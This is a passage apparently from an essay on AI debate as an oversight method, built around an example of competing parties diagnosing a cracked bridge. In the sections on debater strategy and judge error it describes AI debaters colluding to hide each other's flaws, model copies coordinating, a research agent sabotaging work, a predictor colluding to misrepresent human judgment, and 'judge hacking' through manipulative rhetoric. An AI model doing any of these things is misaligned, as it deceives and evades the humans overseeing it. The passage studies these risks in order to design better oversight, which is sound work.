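These odds aren't probabilities of being correct. A has the best odds, even though B is the most likely to be correct under both statistical models. In a three-way cycle, each party's odds depend on the margin in the match between the other two, so winning a match by more can lower a party's own chance. If B improves its win over C from 14–6 to 16–4, B's chance in the lottery falls from 33% to 27%, while A's rises from 44% to 55%. A small change in a close match can also shift the odds sharply. If A beats B 11–9, B's chance is 37.5%, but if B wins that match 11–9, it becomes a Condorcet winner and its chance is 100%.

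### What happens when a duplicate enters

The lottery does much better than Borda when another party makes the same case as one already present. Suppose a duplicate of A joins, with the same record as A against B and C and an even record against A itself. A and its duplicate both usually beat B, so B's average win rate falls to 50%. C usually beats both of them, so its average rises to 53%. Borda now picks C instead of B, although no official has changed their mind about either.

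| Rule | A, B and C | With one duplicate of A | With two duplicates of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Three-way tie | C | C |
| Borda | B | C | C |
| Bradley-Terry, equal hearings | B | C | C |
| Kemeny | B | B and C tie | C |
| Maximal lottery | A 4/9, B 3/9, C 2/9 | A and duplicate share 4/9, B 3/9, C 2/9 | A and duplicates share 4/9, B 3/9, C 2/9 |

Changing the winner takes more duplicates of A under Kemeny's rule than under Borda's. But each duplicate increases the penalty for ranking A last, and with two duplicates C wins.

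*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that this advantage of the lottery is hard to get in any other way. The maximal lottery is the only random rule that meets two requirements, population-consistency and composition-consistency, and no rule that avoids chance can meet both. Population-consistency requires that if two groups of voters would separately accept the same outcome, the rule accepts it when they vote together. Composition-consistency requires the rule to first divide the odds as though each set of duplicates were one option, and then divide each set's share among its members as it would if only they were running.

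*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) distinguishes composition-consistency from a weaker requirement, cloning-consistency, which keeps the other options' odds the same but doesn't specify how the duplicates split their share. If officials usually preferred A to its duplicate, composition-consistency would give A the whole 4/9, while cloning-consistency would allow any split. Real parties are rarely exact duplicates, but if their records differ only slightly, B's and C's odds also change only slightly.

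### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't rule out

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that such difficulties don't come from a poor choice of rule. His theorem concerns rules that turn several people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
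- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- There is no one person whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting on each pair fails the second condition, as the Condorcet paradox shows. Borda's rule fails the last condition. If C had beaten A by 18–2 in the usual 20 hearings, C would have overtaken B by 24 wins to 22, even though the verdicts between B and C were unchanged.

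Arrow's theorem limits a single judge much less than it limits an electorate. A judge who has a consistent ranking can use it. That makes the judge a "dictator" in Arrow's sense, which is objectionable when people with different tastes must share a decision, but not when someone is trying to find out what cracked a girder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow called the theorem's conditions value judgments.

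If the judge's verdicts are inconsistent, the task is to estimate a fact from unreliable evidence, and the last condition is then not desirable. Verdicts between C and A are evidence of C's strength, so they can reasonably affect where C ranks relative to B. Arrow also left out how strongly people prefer one option to another, because he saw no meaningful way to compare strength of feeling between people. But results of 14–6 and 12–8 are comparable if they come from similar judges answering the same kind of question.

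Arrow's theorem applies to a judge who ranks the causes separately on several considerations and then combines the rankings by a fixed rule. If the rule always produces a ranking, respects unanimity and lets no single consideration decide everything, then the order of two causes will sometimes depend on where a third is ranked. An estimate of the truth is only as reliable as its assumptions about the judge's mistakes.

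### How often judges produce cycles

*Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) reports 892 groups of three arguments in which people had compared every pair. Only 3.8% of the groups contained a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Coin flips would produce a cycle in 25% of groups, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles.

People seem to produce fewer cycles when the question has a factual answer. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 252 participants compared motives in pairs, and 8% of the groups of three motives formed cycles. When they ordered ages, heights and weights, the figure was 2.6%.

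Psychologists and economists disagree about whether such cycles are slips or reflect real preferences. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that there was no unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences in individuals. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, looked for it in how long people took to choose between gambles. People choose slowly and are most likely to slip when two options seem nearly equal, so if slips caused the cycles, most cycles should include a slow choice. In two existing datasets, people's usual choices formed cycles in 21% and 15% of the possible cases. In 54% of those cycles in one dataset and 90% in the other, every choice was faster than that person's median.

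In a typical cycle, a person repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, but then preferred the bigger prize when comparing the first and last gambles. A judge could similarly overlook a small difference in the debaters' evidence in each of two matches and notice the larger one in the third. But Birnbaum asked 220 people to make each choice four times, used the repetitions to estimate their error rates, and found that the rate of real cycles was only about 3%. Choices between gambles are also matters of taste, so neither result shows how often a judge of facts would have lasting cyclic preferences.

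Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, produced cycles in 4% to 8% of cases, most often when the three competing models were similar in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them in 21% to 23% of cases, close to what coin flips would produce. When they showed GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders and averaged its verdicts over a set of instructions, the cycles disappeared from the overall results. A debate about one bridge has only one question, so its verdicts can't be averaged over different questions.

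A low rate of cycles can still leave many contests with at least one. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four model judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Eight summaries, like eight debaters, form 56 groups of three. When the judges compared coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of the groups were cycles, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one. In the worst case, one judge produced cycles in 30.4% of the groups for a single document.

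Gupta and Kumar also tested whether a better rule could fix the problem. They ranked the eight systems by win rate, Bradley-Terry scores, Copeland's rule, the order that overrules the fewest verdicts, and a fifth method, then compared each ranking with one based on human ratings of coherence. For any one judge, switching rules changed agreement with the human ranking by at most the equivalent of reordering one of the 28 pairs of systems. Changing the judge mattered far more, with agreement ranging from 0.07 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Gupta and Kumar recommend using cycles to choose documents for people to check.

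Organisers can measure how cyclic a round robin is before they trust its ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use the coefficient of consistency,

$$\zeta=1-\frac{T}{T_{\max}},$$

where $T$ is the number of groups of three that form a cycle and $T_{\max}$ is the largest number possible. If D rejoined the bridge debate and lost to everyone, there would be one cycle out of a possible two, so $\zeta$ would be 0.5. Pokharel and colleagues also measure how much the ranking changes when the judge repeats the whole contest, because a judge can do well on one test and badly on the other. In their tests on housing and emergency care, Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable. Neither test measures accuracy. An official who always blames the weld first and the pier last would pass both.

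### A random draw or no winner

The maximal lottery is a poor way to choose a repair. On the estimates from Kemeny's model, approving B's repair gives a 61% chance of fixing the right part. A draw from the lottery gives

$$\tfrac49(0.26)+\tfrac39(0.61)+\tfrac29(0.13)\approx 0.35,$$

barely more than picking a cause blindly. No draw can be right more often than simply choosing the likeliest answer. The official would also have no good reason to give the public if the draw chose the weld and the crack then grew.

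The lottery makes more sense for setting rewards. The organisers can skip the draw and give A, B and C 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 of the reward. This keeps the total fixed, and a debater and its duplicate would split only what the debater would have got alone. But A would get the most despite being wrong, and B would get less by doing better against C, so the scheme is justified only if protection against duplicates matters a lot.

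Declaring no winner is easier to justify when a real decision depends on the result. There can't be a cycle at the top if an honest party beats every rival, so when one appears, either no party has the right answer, the judge tends to err in at least one match, or chance has distorted the results. An aggregation rule will produce a winner in all three cases without showing which one applies.

Refusing to name a winner can also prevent many mistakes. Suppose four parties meet in a round robin with one hearing per match, the judge sides with the one honest party 80% of the time, and matches between liars are coin flips. If the party with the most wins is the winner and ties are broken at random, the honest party wins 64% of contests. A knockout would do just as well with half the verdicts. But if the organisers name a winner only when a party wins all three of its matches, the honest party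 wins 51% of contests, 34% have no winner, and the share won by a liar falls from 36% to 15%.

The drawback is delay, and, as with a verdict of "none", a party with little hope of winning might try to cause a deadlock. The organisers can limit both problems by saying in advance what happens next. The obvious step in the bridge debate is to hear A against B again, because a split of 12–8 or wider would occur about half the time if the officials were only flipping coins. With 100 hearings, a split of 60–40 or wider would occur only about 6% of the time. If B came out ahead, it would have beaten both rivals, and all five rules would choose it. If A stayed ahead, a sharper photograph of the weld would probably be more useful than further hearings. If the repair can't wait, the official can follow Kemeny's ranking and also report B's loss to A, so that the engineers inspect the weld while replacing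 the bearing.

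## How debaters adapt to the rule

A rule that picks the right winner from one set of debates may stop working once the debaters know it. Training rewards whatever wins, so if the organisers announce Borda's rule, the debaters will learn to run up large margins against weak rivals as well as to win close matches. The organisers therefore have to judge a rule by the arguments it will encourage as well as by how it handles current ones.

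### Announcing the rule in advance

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who commits to a rule before hearing two parties. The rule gives each party's chance of winning for every pair of arguments the two might present. The parties know the facts and want only to win. They can't invent arguments, because the judge checks what they present and a false argument loses. The judge knows how likely each possible set of facts is, but not which one is true, and wants the wrong party to win as rarely as possible.

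In one example, a politician wants to know whether increases in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. The politician believes that 32 of the 40 past increases point one way and 8 the other, but doesn't know which way the 32 point. Two economists know every case, and each argues for one side. The politician has time to check only four cases from each.

Both economists can easily find four cases, so the politician learns nothing when they do. A judge who adds up four equally strong cases from each side ends with the same belief as at the start, according to the formula that Kovařík and Carey derive for independent evidence. But the economist with 32 cases has more choice, with 35,960 ways to pick four, compared with 70 for the economist with 8. The politician can use this difference by asking for cases with some irrelevant feature, such as countries with seven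 letters in their names, because the economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit.

Under Heckett and Conitzer's rule, for each economist, the politician highlights every possible set of four cases with a probability of about 0.45%. A highlighted set beats one that isn't highlighted. For every pair of highlighted sets, the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide which one wins, and publishes the result. The economist who is right will have about 162 highlighted sets to choose from, and the other will have 0.3 on average. If the wrong economist has one, each of the right economist's sets has an even chance of beating it, and only one needs to. Heckett and Conitzer calculate that the wrong economist wins at most 0.0035% of the time, so the politician's accuracy is over 99.99%.

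No one could apply this rule by hand. The politician recognises 200 periods of history that either economist might cite, which makes about 65 million possible sets for each economist, and the rule needs a table covering every pair of sets. A computer could generate the table, but the official in the bridge debate would struggle to explain to the public why the repair depended on a random mark. The rule also measures only which side has more arguments. That suits the politician's question, which is about a count, but not the bridge debate, where one clear photograph of a girder can outweigh thirty ambiguous entries in a maintenance log.

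### When parties can't see each other's arguments

The economist who is right has to know which sets the opponent could present in order to pick a set that beats the opponent's. If the parties don't know this, the judge can rank all the arguments at random, giving each argument a separate place for each party that could use it, and publish the ranking. The party that presents the higher-ranked argument wins. Each party should then present its highest-ranked argument, whatever the opponent does.

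Each available argument is equally likely to rank highest. If the right party has 10,000 arguments and the wrong party has 100, the wrong party wins about 1% of the time (100 in 10,100). In the minimum-wage example, the error rate would be 0.2% (70 in 36,030) when ranking sets of four cases and 20% (8 in 40) when ranking single cases. Asking for four cases helps so much because the number of possible sets grows much faster than the number of cases.

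Heckett and Conitzer also show that other rules can't always improve much on the random ranking. They construct debates in which the right party has $m$ arguments, the wrong party has $n$, and every rule has an error of at least $n/2m$. When the parties know each other's arguments, the smallest possible error falls much faster as the ratio of $m$ to $n$ grows.

Having more arguments can hurt the right party if it doesn't know which arguments its opponent has. Suppose there are three possible arguments, and the rule makes them beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. If the wrong party has one argument and the right party has only the one that beats it, the right party always wins. But if the right party has all three and doesn't know which one its opponent has, it can't tell which to use, and no rule can bring the error below one in six.

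### Rules that leave something to chance

The judge can sometimes make fewer errors by tossing a coin for some pairs of arguments than by always naming a winner. Heckett and Conitzer give an example with three arguments that form a rock-paper-scissors cycle and a fourth outside it. In 90% of cases, each party has one argument from the cycle and the right party's argument beats the wrong party's, so the judge should pick the party whose argument wins. In the remaining cases, one party has only the fourth argument or the parties have several each, and the best choice for one case is the worst for another. Tossing a coin whenever the fourth argument appears gives an error rate of 5%, while any rule that always names a winner has an error rate of at least 5.6%.

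A good rule may also lead the parties themselves to choose at random. In a similar example, the best rule again has an error of 5%, but any rule that gives both parties a predictable best choice has an error of at least 10%. This is awkward for organisers who want honest parties to follow one fixed strategy.

A computer can quickly work out how often a given rule picks the wrong party, but finding out whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Heckett and Conitzer prove this by turning any list of conditions on a set of switches into a set of debates that has a perfect judging rule only if some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Organisers can still find good rules, as the minimum-wage example shows, but they may be unable to tell whether a better one exists.

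In the theory, the judge can also commit to any rule. This is harder in a debate with several turns, because the judge hears only one course of the argument and so can't reward B for the reply B would have given if A had opened differently. Heckett and Conitzer don't settle whether their bounds hold under this restriction, and they leave debates among three or more parties to future research.

### More rivals under the same rule

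The random ranking extends easily to more parties, because each available argument is still equally likely to come first. If the right party has $m$ arguments and its $k$ rivals have $n_1,\ldots,n_k$, then

$$P(\text{right party wins})=\frac{m}{m+n_1+\cdots+n_k}.$$

When one debater has 10,000 arguments and each rival has 100, the error rises from about 1% with one rival to about 4% with four. The four rivals together have four times as many chances to hold the top-ranked argument, even though none of them has become more convincing.

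This gives a dishonest company a reason to enter the same party many times. A hundred copies of a party with 100 arguments would win half the time against a single party with 10,000 arguments. The judge could keep exact copies from helping by giving each argument a single place in the ranking, however many parties can use it. A reworded argument would still get its own place unless someone noticed that it made the same point.

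Extra rivals weaken the highlighting rule less. Suppose four rivals have eight cases each, and a party wins if its set of cases beats the set from every rival. The rivals have about 1.3 highlighted sets between them, and the chance that the party with 32 cases has no set that beats them all is less than 0.03%. The rivals gain nothing by forming an alliance, because that set wins whatever they present. But the right party must know what all four could present.

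### Running out the clock

Outside these idealised rules, judges have limited patience, and debaters can exploit that. Kovařík and Carey model a debate in which one side raises an apparent problem that takes a turn to explain away. Suppose A points out that the maintenance log has no entry for March. B uses a turn to show that the inspectors came in early April instead, and A then finds another gap. A's points are true but unimportant, and A can keep raising them until the judge stops listening and goes with a first impression. In a worse version, each problem takes one turn to raise and several to explain.

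If B has one rival who raises a new point each turn, B can answer every point. If A, C and D each raise one, B faces three new points before each reply and, answering one per turn, has answered 10 out of 30 after ten rounds. The organisers can't fix this by giving the honest party extra turns, since they don't know which party is honest. Two-party matches remove the imbalance, which is a reason to prefer them even if the judge could follow four speakers.

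### Why more rivals encourage gambling

A player who is behind in the board game Go may start a large fight that will probably make the final score worse, because only winning counts. Irving and colleagues expect debaters to take similar risks when the judge gives only a win or a loss. This could be useful if a losing debater searches for a subtle argument that has a small chance of being important. But the debater could also gamble on a misleading argument, because it has little to lose.

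When a debater faces more rivals, it may do better to gamble even if it has a good argument. Suppose the judge scores each debater, the highest score wins, and a rival's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A debater can make a safe argument that scores 0.6, or a risky one that has a 40% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. The safe argument wins only if every rival scores below 0.6, which becomes less likely as rivals are added, while a successful gamble beats any number of them.

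| Number of rivals | Safe argument wins | Gamble wins |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 22% | 40% |

The gamble has the lower average score, 0.4 against 0.6, but it becomes the better choice as soon as there is a second rival.

The other debaters will adapt as well. Suppose every debater can choose either the safe argument or the gamble, and the judge breaks ties at random. With two debaters, the safe argument is better whatever the other does. With three, they can't all play safe at equilibrium, because any one of them could raise its chance of winning from 33% to 40% by gambling. In one equilibrium, each debater gambles five times out of seven. Adding the third debater then makes the arguments worse on average, lowering their mean score from 0.6 to about 0.46.

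Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other the opposite score. A gamble that lowers a debater's average score would then lower its average reward. With more than two debaters, the organisers could reward each one with its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The rewards would still add up to zero, and the safe argument would earn 0.2 more than the gamble with any number of rivals.

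The drawback is that this gives parties less reason to expose one another. If B's photograph takes 0.3 off A's score, B gains 0.3 when A is the only rival, but only 0.1 when B has three rivals. The judge would also have to give scores that mean the same thing from one debate to the next, which is harder than naming a winner.

### Coalitions, duplicates and help for a rival

Two debaters can't both gain by taking turns at winning. Irving and colleagues therefore argue that even if debaters remember their past debates, their best strategy is to treat each one separately. With three debaters, two can gain at the third's expense. Suppose A, B and C would each win a third of their debates. A and C could agree to ignore the flaws in each other's cases, attack only B and alternate as winner. If this always defeats B, A and C each win half, although the total reward has not changed. Neither has to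 lie, because they only leave out flaws the judge would have wanted to know about.

Such an agreement lasts only if A and C can recognise each other and expect to meet again, because either could win today's debate by exposing the other. Copies of the same model may need no agreement, because each can predict what the other will do. The organisers could hide the debaters' identities and change the groups between debates, but a model might still recognise its own style of argument.

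A company can also gain an ally by entering a duplicate, and the most useful duplicate is often a copy of another company's party. If the official names the most convincing party, the company behind the weld gains by entering a second party that argues for the bearing, because the two bearing parties then split their support. In the three-way cycle from the round robin, a duplicate of A made C the winner under Borda's rule, so C's company gains from copying A. Organisers who check only for companies entering several parties for their own answer would miss both tactics. A deposit for each entry, like those in the blockchain tournaments, makes duplicates more expensive but doesn't help if one duplicate is enough, as in Sornwanee's model, where one extra party can lead every other party to back the lie.

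A party can also gain by helping one rival beat another. If the parties in the same cycle play a knockout in which A meets B first and C waits in the final, C wins 51% of the time. C would much rather face A, which it beats 65% of the time, than B, which it beats only 30% of the time. Now suppose C gives A a misleading but persuasive reply to B's best argument, and A's chance of beating B rises from 60% to 80%. C's chance of winning the contest becomes

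$$0.8(0.65)+0.2(0.30)=0.58.$$

B's chance falls from 28% to 14%, although B is the honest party and C has not argued against it in front of the judge. The organisers could make every party file its evidence before the draw, when nobody knows which rival to help. C could still help A in general if B were the only rival it feared.

### When competing advisers reveal the truth

Economists have studied a related problem, in which several advisers with their own interests try to influence one decision. The advisers usually care about what the decision-maker does, while debaters care about being named the winner. These goals coincide in the bridge debate if each company earns money from the repair its system recommends.

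Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider advisers who can prove what they say but may withhold facts. If at least one adviser wants the truth known, whatever the truth is, then the advisers reveal all the facts in the only equilibrium. When the bearing is at fault, B wants the official to know it and can produce the photograph, but when the fault is at the bolt hole, no party gains by mentioning it.

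Competition between advisers is generally not enough to make up for a decision-maker's lack of sophistication or information, but Milgrom and Roberts find that it can be if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. In other settings, the decision-maker also needs a good deal of scepticism. Suppose A must have the weld's inspection record but hasn't shown it. A sceptical official would ask why, but an official who considers only what the parties present would miss the omission.

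Advisers who can't prove anything may still be useful if the question has several parts. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) proves that two or more advisers can then usually reveal everything, however far their interests are from the decision-maker's. *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2014) tested a small version with people. The decision-maker chose left or right and up or down, and two advisers knew which combination was correct. When the answer was left and up, the payoffs in one of the games were as follows:

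| Decision | First adviser | Second adviser | Decision-maker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Left, up | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Right, up | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Left, down | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Right, down | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Neither adviser's first choice is the correct decision. The first prefers left and down, and the second prefers right and up. But suppose the decision-maker listens to the first adviser only about left and right, and to the second only about up and down. If the second truthfully says "up", the first can only choose between left-up, worth 20, and right-up, worth nothing, so it truthfully says "left". The second has the same reason to tell the truth if the first does.

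People found the correct answer more often with two advisers than with one. They followed the theory much more closely when each adviser could speak only about its own part of the question. The method worked less well when the researchers ruled out one of the four combinations, because the advice could point to an impossible answer and the decision-maker had to guess who had lied. A bridge official could do the same by asking one company what to repair and another how soon, but only if each company's interests match the official's on the part it answers.

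### Giving every party access to the evidence

Competition can also lead advisers to hide more than they would if they worked together. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the better drug probably works. Each company can either let patients find out whether its drug works for them or reveal nothing. The table gives each company's share of the patients.

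| What the companies do | First company | Second company |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both reveal nothing | 25% | 25% |
| Only the first reveals | 20% | 40% |
| Only the second reveals | 40% | 20% |
| Both reveal | 34% | 34% |

Both companies would gain if both revealed their test results, but each does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does. So patients learn nothing, although a joint venture between the companies would tell them everything. If each company could also test its rival's drug, it would publish any bad results it found, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

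Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition never reveals less than collusion would, whatever the advisers want, if and only if each adviser can reveal alone any further information the group could reveal together. If the group would gain from revealing more, at least one adviser must gain individually, and that adviser can reveal the extra information alone. If all the advisers also have access to the same evidence, adding another can't reduce the information revealed in the least informative equilibrium.

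In the bridge case, this is a reason to give all four parties the same photographs, logs and survey data, and to let each test the others' claims. If only the bearing company can inspect the bearing, adding three more companies may reveal nothing about it.

The theorem assumes a decision-maker who can take in any amount of information without time or effort, so no adviser can bury a rival's evidence under useless material. Extra advisers therefore do no harm in this setting, but they can when they stall a judge with limited patience. The theorem also assumes that the advisers act at the same time. When they take turns, as debaters do, each may stay silent for fear that speaking will provoke others to reveal something worse.

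### Advisers with different faults

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of theory to AI systems. A user consults several AI advisers, each with its own aims. Suppose the user is a doctor, and each adviser wants good treatment for her patients but also favors the drugs of the company that built it. No adviser can be trusted alone. But every drug has only one maker, so if all the makers take part, their biases cancel when the advisers' aims are averaged.

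Let $u(a,y)$ be the value to Alice of taking action $a$ when the facts are $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be its value to adviser $i$. Collina and colleagues assume that there are weights $w_i$, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant $c$ such that

$$\left|\sum_i w_iU_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\right|\le\varepsilon$$

for every action and every set of facts. In other words, some weighted average of the advisers' aims comes within $\varepsilon$ of Alice's, apart from a constant that doesn't affect her choice. Alice doesn't need to know the weights.

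They prove that at any equilibrium Alice then does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser, provided that such an adviser could lead her to the best action. If any one adviser switched to telling her everything she needs, Alice would take the best action. At equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so each likes the equilibrium outcome at least as much as the outcome of that action. The equilibrium outcome therefore also scores at least as well on the weighted average of their aims. Since that average is close to Alice's own aim, she can't be much worse off than if she had taken the best action.

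In another version, Alice tests all the advisers first and then relies only on the one that serves her best. This is closer to picking a winner, and the guarantee holds without the condition about finding the best action. In simulations, Alice did at least as well as the theory predicted.

Collina and colleagues also tested the assumption that an average of faulty advisers can resemble a user who is unlike any of them. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then created 100 slightly different advisers by rephrasing its instructions. The best weighted average matched the original judgments substantially better than the best single adviser did. They found the same when they compared models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers. Neither test involved advisers trying to persuade a human judge.

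The assumption fails if the advisers share an interest that Alice doesn't have. Suppose instead that four companies advise the bridge official, whose payoff runs from 0 to 1. Each company values the official's aims but gets an extra 0.3 if its own repair goes ahead. With equal weights, every repair has the same average bonus of 0.075. If the official must choose one of the four repairs, the constant removes this bonus, so $\varepsilon$ is zero.

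If the official can also leave the girder alone and monitor the crack, which earns the companies nothing, the average is tilted towards repair by 0.075. The best constant halves this gap, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.0375 and the official may lose up to 0.075. If the companies form a cartel and each gets 0.3 from any repair, no set of weights reduces the tilt. The guarantee then allows a loss of up to 0.3, and the official might approve a repair that the bridge doesn't need. The four companies now act much like one adviser, and *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) points out that a single misaligned adviser faces no competitive pressure.

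The proof also covers only the case where one adviser changes strategy alone. It doesn't rule out a coalition whose members all gain by changing together, and the cartel is one way to form such a coalition, even among companies that began with opposed interests.

Adding an adviser with the opposite bias would help the official, such as a budget office that gets an extra 0.3 if the official decides to monitor the crack. If the budget office has half the weight and the companies share the other half, the average bonus is 0.15 for every option, which brings $\varepsilon$ back to zero. Adding a fifth repair company would not help if it joined the cartel.

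## How one judge's errors grow with the number of parties

Even if the four companies compete honestly and share all their evidence, the official may misread it. Adding another company gives the official one more case that might be wrongly convincing, but also one more critic who might expose flaws in the other cases. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on the kind of mistakes the official makes.

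### Random and systematic errors

Random errors vary from one hearing to the next. For example, an official who is tired one afternoon may overlook the date on a photograph but would probably notice it the next morning. Systematic errors recur at every hearing, as when an official mistakes confidence for competence.

Buhl and colleagues worry only about a judge's systematic errors, because they expect random ones to cancel out over the many debates used in training. Their safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, and it relies on debate training to make the agent honest.

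Suppose a judge errs at random, siding with the liar in 40% of debates whatever the lie. The honest debater still wins about 6,000 of 10,000 debates, so training favors honesty. A second judge is right 90% of the time against most lies, but only 30% of the time against a lie that comes with an impressive graph. This judge may look better in early tests, when few debaters use graphs. But a liar with a graph wins 70% of the time, so the debaters will learn to lie with graphs.

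A developer therefore has to show that the human's systematic error is small, and that the model trained to predict the human's verdicts adds little error. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where the developer can compare verdicts with known answers. They acknowledge that a judge who does well on those subjects may do badly on others, and that it is hard to say how much systematic error is acceptable. A capable predictor might also misrepresent human judgment on purpose, perhaps by colluding with the agent in training.

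They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. The remedies they mention include better tools for judges and a rule that lets debaters block types of claims that people usually get wrong.

The reason for setting random error aside applies to training and to uses where a few wrong answers do little harm. But the bridge official makes only one decision, and a random error can send the repair crew to the wrong part of the bridge just as a bias can.

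### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the human judge as an oracle. In computer science, an oracle is a source of answers that a program can consult without knowing how it works. Because people can answer the same question differently on different occasions, Irving's oracle gives each question a probability distribution over answers:

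$$H: X \rightarrow \Delta Y,$$

where $X$ is the set of questions and $\Delta Y$ the set of distributions over answers.

Debate is a shortcut for a much longer procedure that would consult the human on every point that matters. Suppose the long procedure would give a safe answer if the human made no mistakes. Irving asks what debate can still achieve if the human is wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions and nobody knows which ones. He weights each question by how often it comes up, using a distribution $\mu$.

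Irving's remedy is to let one debater choose the human's mistakes. Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human's answers to some questions with whatever he likes, as long as those questions make up no more than $\varepsilon$ of $\mu$. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, at equilibrium Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size.

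Suppose B's whole case in the bridge debate depends on how the official reads one photograph. An opponent with this power would reject that reading, and B would lose. If B also had temperature records and a pattern of wear on the girder, each enough on its own to prove the point, the opponent would have to reject the official's reading of all three.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, raised two problems in the comments. The first is that no experiment seems able to measure $\varepsilon$ on questions whose answers nobody can check. For the second, Dai imagined a debate about one particular computer program, with the human replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given program will eventually stop. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of the questions about all programs, so Bob could reject every relevant answer without reaching his limit. Alice could then win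 only if she could prove her claim without the oracle.

Dai was unsure how far the analogy applied, but it fits the bridge case well. If Bob's limit is 1% of all the questions that bridge officials answer in a year, every question about this girder may fall within it, in which case B's three separate lines of evidence would be no better than one.

Irving answered the question about measurement but did not address the analogy with computer programs. He suggested that, on some questions, developers could get more accurate answers by giving a team of experts more time, then use those answers to estimate the error rate. Or they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that the second method "isn't amazing", because it sets the limit by what is useful instead of what is safe.

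Choosing $\mu$ is also difficult, because $\mu$ could describe either the questions people normally face or the questions that reach the judge after trained debaters have chosen what to argue about. Developers can observe the second set directly, but the two may be very different. A judge who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong on half the questions in a debate if the debaters keep steering towards that 1%.

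Bob also needs a way to tell the organisers which answers he rejects, because the full list would be too long to write down. Irving uses a copy of Bob, as in cross-examination. The organisers save this copy, called Cliff, before the debate and ask him about each question as it comes up, resetting him every time. They also test Cliff on sample questions to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. The weakness is that Cliff must have thought through much of the debate before it starts.

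This protocol has only one critic. If A, C and D could each reject a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the official's answers about B's case, together they could reject up to $3\varepsilon$, and B would need a stronger argument than against a single opponent. The organisers could instead set one limit for all three to share, but then rivals with different theories of the crack would have to agree on which answers to reject.

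Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the approach needed a richer account of human error. People make more mistakes when ill, rushed or stressed, and many of those mistakes are close to random, but a manipulator can predict the mistakes that manipulation causes. A single $\varepsilon$ does not distinguish the two kinds, although a debater can deliberately exploit only the predictable kind.

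### Debaters who look for the judge's weaknesses

Carro and colleagues use the term judge hacking for AI systems learning to exploit a judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. They credit the term to Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), whose *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. According to Carro and colleagues, that paper also stresses that a judge must be reliable on the worst claims debaters can steer towards, not just accurate on average.

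The average can mislead. Suppose 5% of the false arguments about the bridge would fool the official, and a dishonest party can predict the official's reactions well enough to test 20 arguments in private. It has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. If three dishonest parties each test 20 different arguments, the chance that at least one party succeeds rises to 95%.

An experiment with 369 people shows that such weaknesses exist, at least in two-party debates. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, researchers at Brown University rewrote one side's speeches in debates about detective stories, without changing the facts of the story. The rewritten speeches were longer, were full of jargon, relied on an early claim, or contained logical fallacies. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side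 was right or wrong. The four styles had similar effects, but the experiment was too small to confirm any one of them separately.

Speaking order made a larger difference. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. There were only four stories, and each kept the same order throughout, so some of this gap may come from differences between the stories.

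The rewritten speeches were probably more effective than average, because the researchers kept only those that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But the debaters were following instructions, and debaters trained against human judges might discover better tricks.

Only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. If noticing a trick helps people resist it, an extra party could be useful just by pointing the trick out. The experiment can't confirm this, because the judges who noticed may have been better at judging anyway.

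### How another party can help or harm

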